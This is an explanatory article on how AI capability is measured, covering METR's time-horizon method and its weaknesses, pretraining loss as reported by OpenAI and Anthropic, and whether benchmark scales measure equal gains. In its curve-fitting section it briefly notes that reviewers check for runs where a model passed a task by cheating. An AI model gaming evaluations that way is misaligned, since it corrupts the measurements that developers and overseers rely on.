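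The original paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues ignored the failures, partly because contractors often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as getting bored. The pay also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But ignoring failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the fast ones. The contractors' own time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although they could spend up to eight paid hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made this figure too low.

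The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be one reason why Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. When no one had successfully completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length. The lengths of 21 tasks in the original paper and most of the longest tasks in the January 2026 suite are estimates.

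### Fitting the curve

METR connects each AI model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and edit files, and has it attempt each task several times. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's web page now describes six. Reviewers check for runs in which the model got a passing score by cheating. Each run then counts as a success or a failure, and METR fits this curve to the results:

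p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulties from models' scores, but METR gets them from human times. METR can therefore fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of the others. The steepness is also set for each model rather than for each task.

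In terms of odds, the formula is simply (h/t)^β. With β = 0.6, every doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.66. Setting the odds equal to p/(1 − p) and solving for t gives the length of task on which the model should succeed at any chosen rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 are close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. Multiplying by 12 hours gives 1 hour 11 minutes. The table also shows other success rates and a steeper curve with the same 50% horizon.

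| Success rate | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 56 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

Only the figures in the middle of the table are close to measurements. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, so the data don't support a figure of 56 or 121 hours. At the other end, according to an estimate in the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

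METR's published 80% horizon also depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Because the curve has only two fitted parameters, h and β, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same 80% horizon as older models. The model may still have become more reliable on short tasks.

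METR gives tasks from large families less weight, as described earlier, and estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap. It randomly samples task families, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refits the curve. In the original paper, METR did this 10,000 times. The published 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

### A graded measure built from passes and failures

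The time horizon can take any value, but each run used to calculate it is scored as a pass or a fail. The measure is graded because the tasks vary in length. A model that fails every eight-hour task can still improve on one-hour tasks, so its time horizon rises gradually, while its score on a single hard test would stay at zero. Partial progress on a task doesn't count. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem, and a model that gets most of the way to that score fails.

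Kwa and colleagues tried using the partial scores instead of passes and failures, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They thought the longer figure was an overstatement, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person in half of attempts.

A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% time horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

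METR has since proposed a measure that doesn't use pass marks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 when people do the work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, but it considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The measure can register gains that small, but these results come from a single project.

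### The published trend

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

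The researchers trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the line moves up without becoming steeper.

Changing the tasks can still alter the slope of the trend line. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The line became steeper because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, although the models had not changed.

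| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| Old suite, recalculated January 2026 | since 2023 | 165 days |
| New suite, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Old suite, recalculated January 2026 | since 2024 | 109 days |
| New suite, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites, partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. The table gives shorter doubling times for later starting dates, but the estimates since 2024 are based on few models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, found that four growth curves fitted the data equally well.

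Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next revision on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement and were harder for models. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, puts the latest horizons, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

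Those figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, but the first published figure was seven months.

### The limits of the task suite

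Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported that METR first gave the model a horizon of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. After METR corrected an error in its calculation, Lee reported 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so the result could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. David Rein of METR stressed at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

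The suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, it contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. When a bootstrap sample leaves out most of those five, almost nothing pulls the curve down, and the horizon becomes very long.

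With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will succeed on 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. METR's tasks therefore covered the upper half of the curve and part of the lower half, but not the part where success falls towards zero. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and the same β would succeed on 54% of the 30-hour tasks, so it would have a better than even chance on every task in the suite.

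METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision had already helped by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in May, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of the new suite, at roughly 16 hours. The day it published the model's result, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

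Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to be timed doing them too. If half of the attempts on a 16-hour task fail after the full 16 hours, timing three successful attempts takes 96 hours of specialist work, and a suite needs dozens of such tasks. METR's researchers say they did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people on them were so expensive.

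### Choices in the analysis

As the suite ran out of hard tasks, METR's results came to depend more on its choice of analysis methods. The March note tests this mostly on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was the most sensitive to that choice.

On 3 March, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. It had set a penalty on steep curves, a common statistical device, too strongly, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

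Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimate. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. METR tested the effect by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the model's record was now better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

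METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. It checked each method by leaving out one task family, fitting the rest and predicting the results on the missing one. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model did best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information.

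The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Removing them changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. On one of these, Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0% and Opus 4.6 had 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that a few tasks can change the result substantially.

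| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published, with the penalty error | about 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

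All of these estimates lie within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but every alternative is lower than the corrected figure. If METR had made different reasonable choices, it would probably have published a shorter horizon for this model.

### Errors in the human times

METR was least sure about the noise adjustment in the table. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than their ratings, since some were rated that long only because someone took unusually long or guessed too high. This makes the best models' estimated horizons too long.

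METR gauged the effect by adding random errors to the human times, measuring how much the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the result is very uncertain. Adding about as much random error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a cruder check, METR treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

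ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in human times that comes from timing few people on each task and relying on researchers' guesses. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR's noise adjustment lowered them. Including the uncertainty in human times made the models' intervals 14% wider.

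The reanalysis also tested the effect of human times that were all wrong in the same direction. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. On a logarithmic chart, a constant factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

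An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose that all the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour in February 2025 would stay the same, but Opus 4.6's horizon a year later would drop from 12 hours to 6. The doubling time over that year would then be 4.6 months instead of 3.3. The long-run trend would change little, because going from GPT-2's two seconds to 12 hours takes more than 14 doublings, and halving the last figure removes only one. Since most of the long tasks have no measured human times, such an error could make the recent acceleration look larger or smaller than it was. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, a related bias that METR's public data can't rule out.

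Kwa and colleagues saw this kind of error when they applied their method to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They used the annotators' estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew the code. Four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the estimates for two longer problems were about right. Weak models, which could solve only the easiest problems, therefore got horizons that were far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was similar on both. The horizon on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

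### What a time horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work on its own, but AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task would be fixing faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

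The people whose times METR uses are also new to the work, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters by giving contractors some real issues from one of METR's own code projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. AI models failed it in all of about 30 attempts, which is less surprising for a 93-minute task than for a five-minute one.

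Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, according to the January note. Time may not be a good guide to difficulty for every kind of work. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with the models' success rate.

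A company can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about one minute. Doubling the horizon to 24 hours would raise the chance of success on a 12-hour task only from 50% to 60%. It also wouldn't halve the human effort, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

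Very long horizons are hard even to define. All of the tasks in the original suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that a model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR pointed out in its January note that the suite can't distinguish between these, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

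## Measuring capability by how well a model predicts text

METR has to time people on its tasks, and most of those tasks are now too easy for the strongest models. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text it has not seen. Measuring it requires only text that the developer kept out of training, with no tasks or human times. Companies have tracked pretraining loss internally for years but rarely published it. OpenAI released its figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

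### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Only p, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, counts towards the loss. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at one position, 0.5 at the next and 0.1 at a third. The three values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, their average, is 1.03 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model does as well as if it were guessing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss, but a probability of 0 makes the loss infinite.

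A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits.

Machine learning researchers usually use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, OpenAI's figure of 0.91 for GPT-4 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48, and its figure of 0.76 for a recent model corresponds to 2.14. If OpenAI used base 2, the perplexities would be 1.88 and 1.69. With either base, 0.76 is 16% lower than 0.91, so the recent model could compress the test text into a file 16% smaller.

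Small differences in loss add up over a passage. A drop of 0.15 multiplies the probability the model gives a typical 20-token passage by about 20, and that of a typical 100-token passage by about three million.

Loss needs no pass mark because every token contributes a number rather than a success or failure. If a model raises the probability of a difficult token from 0.10 to 0.12, its loss falls, even if it still ranks another token first. Ordinary text also mixes easy predictions, such as a closing bracket, with very hard ones, such as the result of a calculation. This gives it a range of difficulty that benchmark designers have to build in deliberately, so one dataset can serve for many generations of models.

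### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more data, larger models and more computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power C, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in training, the relationship was roughly

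loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Developers could train a series of small models, extend the line and predict the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it.

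A pure power law implies that enough computing power would bring the loss close to zero. But no model can predict text perfectly, since a writer could often have chosen a different word. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and 1.69 is the estimated floor for the kind of text in that data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It gives 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, nearly five times the data and about the same computing budget. Chinchilla did clearly better on benchmarks, although its total loss was only 3% lower. The part of its loss above the floor was 19% lower, so a small change in total loss can reflect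 a large improvement.

These laws predict the loss of a model, but not the abilities that come with it.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and, eventually, to set shared limits on development. The essay reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's internal codebase. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its progress in pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

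| Loss | Perplexity (natural logarithms) | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

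OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce those results. Pachocki also reports major advances in cybersecurity at losses below 0.8.

Pachocki matched these abilities to loss values only after seeing them, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance where they would appear. The table's one prediction, for losses of 0.68 to 0.70, would be hard to prove wrong because he does not know what the new abilities will be.

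His case for loss rests partly on how quickly benchmarks wear out. The ones that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around the time of GPT-4, while he expects loss to stay informative. But he concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their results hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Its value depends on new abilities appearing as it falls.
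- It does not register advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable, but it does not lower their perplexity.
- The floor is unknown. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable.

The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how much a given drop matters. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 48% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed 25%. A further fall to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable loss in the first case and 15% in the second. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence. A slowing curve alone would therefore not show whether research had stalled or models were approaching the floor.

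### The sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis that fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models.

The flat stretch coincides with a pause in the growth of pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. An Epoch AI researcher estimated that a run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, which OpenAI also needed for experiments and for serving users.

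Pachocki attributes the drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI automating the work. A commenter on the LessWrong forum gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), writing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. If this is right, the recent pace includes a one-off catch-up. The loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, which may be a better guide to the underlying rate than either line.

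Part of the curve's shape could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the data may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the −ln p values for a passage add up to 1,000. The loss is 1.00 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.11 if it splits it into 900, although the model predicted the passage equally well. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would make later models look worse than they were and hide some progress after GPT-4, but it could not explain a fall that began two years later.

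Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out data. Ord has pointed out that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which could lower their loss on a code dataset by more than their general ability has improved. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape. Publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose would help settle the question.

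### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

To show how much this matters, Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these figures:

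| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. The similar losses suggest that OpenAI built all three models on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. If so, pretraining stayed roughly the same, and nearly all the gain came from later training and from letting the model reason before it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

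GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking the two by loss puts them in the wrong order. Ranking by loss works better when the models have had similar later training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and of the two, GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but this result fits Kaplan's view, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

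However, the index probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so an index with more weight on tasks that are hard to check might show a smaller gain from GPT-4o to o3. The gain is large enough that it would be unlikely to disappear altogether.

### Why two laboratories' curves differ in height

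Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models and also falls over time. Faisal notes that the curve's values cannot be compared with OpenAI's because each company uses its own data and units.

A model's loss depends heavily on the text used to measure it. DeepMind estimated that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69 on its mixture of text. GPT-3.5's loss was only 0.99 because OpenAI measured it on code, whose strict grammar and frequent repetition make it easier to predict. The loss also depends on the tokenizer and the base of the logarithm. Changing from natural logarithms to base 2 makes every loss 44% larger.

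The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every point by the same factor. The date of a bend and the ratio between the slopes before and after it stay the same. Changing the base would therefore alter OpenAI's figure of 0.156 a year but not its sevenfold acceleration. Changing the test data can alter the shape too, because models may improve faster on code than on prose.

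Laboratories could avoid the problem by testing their models on the same text and reporting the loss per character or per byte instead of per token. The text would have to be recent enough that no model had trained on it. The test would also have to use the pretrained models from before reinforcement learning, and companies rarely let outsiders run those versions.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

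Outsiders can run this kind of test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov used nine datasets of code, web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers.

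He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from two things:

ECI = constant + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score among models with equal perplexity. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would have happened even if perplexity had stayed the same.

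Ivanov got nearly the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. He takes this as evidence that OpenAI's choice of code matters little. This supports the method but does not rule out the problem Ord described in OpenAI's own figures, because OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the developers of open models did not.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, but with only 19 models there is some room for doubt. The release date also reflects everything other than perplexity that improved over time, including training towards popular benchmarks. The two rates describe slightly different groups, since the 6.9 points come from all 19 models and the 13.3 from the leaders. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the strongest closed models.

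OpenAI's history suggests that the share of capability gains from pretraining varies greatly from one period to another. According to Mowshowitz, the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. Judging by the loss, nearly all of that gain came from outside pretraining. But the loss fell sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

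### What a low loss is evidence of

Loss is most reliable when one developer uses it to compare its own pretrained models on the same unseen text. There, it reflects improvements from better data, better methods and larger models. Measuring only the computing power used in training would miss much of this, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to keep up with the earlier growth trend in computing power.

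Prediction loss is a poor guide to the capability of finished products, as Patel and colleagues found when they compared it with reasoning models' actual scores. A model's loss can even be high for reasons unrelated to its ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens zero probability, yet it could be very capable.

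Pachocki and Kaplan also disagree about what the later stages of training do. Pachocki says that a model gets its abilities from pretraining and that the later stages draw them out. On this view, GPT-4o's pretrained model already had much of o3's ability in latent form, and loss measured that potential correctly. Kaplan treats reinforcement learning as a source of capability in its own right. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 fit both views, since a score cannot show whether training revealed a skill or created it.

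If pretraining fixes the abilities that later training can draw out, gains at a constant loss should shrink as developers get better at drawing them out. If reinforcement learning instead adds new abilities, the gains could continue for much longer. Ivanov's formula assumes a constant yearly gain, so it cannot show whether the gains are slowing. A developer could test this by applying each new generation of reinforcement learning to the same old pretrained model and recording whether the improvements get smaller.

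## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Capability also improved seven times as fast only if each 0.01 drop in loss represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the curve. Many other claims rest on a similar assumption. For example, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

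Claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that a new model was a big leap, require an interval scale, on which every step stands for the same gain. Calling a model ten times better also requires a true zero. The Celsius scale lacks one, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure supports either kind of claim and that most AI scores can only rank models.

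Equal steps on a scale don't always mean equal gains, because a score reflects the skill a test measures, and that skill in turn reflects the ability people care about. A ranking survives even if both relationships are loose, since someone who beats a classmate on a maths test is probably better at maths. The size of a gap carries over only if both are almost exact, so scoring 6 out of 10 instead of 4 doesn't make someone 50% better at maths. Both are almost exact in sprinting, where a person who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, only the first is. Coaches can time how fast players run, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better at football.

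### One series, three shapes

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the first five score 50%, 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8% on the same test. The table also lists the odds and log-odds of a right answer.

| Model | Score | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 3.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 4.4 | 81 |

The models rank in the same order by raw score, log-odds or odds, but progress looks different on each scale. It slows on a chart of raw scores, with gains of 25 points, then 15, 6.4 and 2.4. It is a straight line on a chart of log-odds, and it accelerates on a chart of odds (the exponential of the log-odds), with gains of 2, 6, 18 and 54.

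Each column resembles a published measure. The first is an ordinary benchmark score, and the second is in the kind of unit used for ability in item response theory. If every question were a one-hour task and the steepness β in METR's formula were 1, the odds would equal the model's time horizon in hours.

Lewis makes this point about two real charts, the straight line of the ECI and the steep upward curve of time horizons in hours, and calls them "essentially the same picture." The ECI has recently risen 14 points a year, and the horizon doubles with roughly every five points, so a year's progress can be described as either 14 more points or a sevenfold increase in hours.

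### Percentages, index points and loss

The gain in ability that a percentage point represents depends on which questions the designer chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) uses the 300 problems of FrontierMath as an example. A model whose score rises by 20 points has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. Even the ranking of two systems can be unclear, for example when one solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and the other solves 60% and 5%.

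The value of a point also depends on what the AI is used for. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may matter, because anything less reliable is useless. For an AI that looks for scientific breakthroughs, even rare successes could be transformative.

Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear. It says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. Under a straight line, which fitted the data equally well, the second gain would be only about two-thirds of the first.

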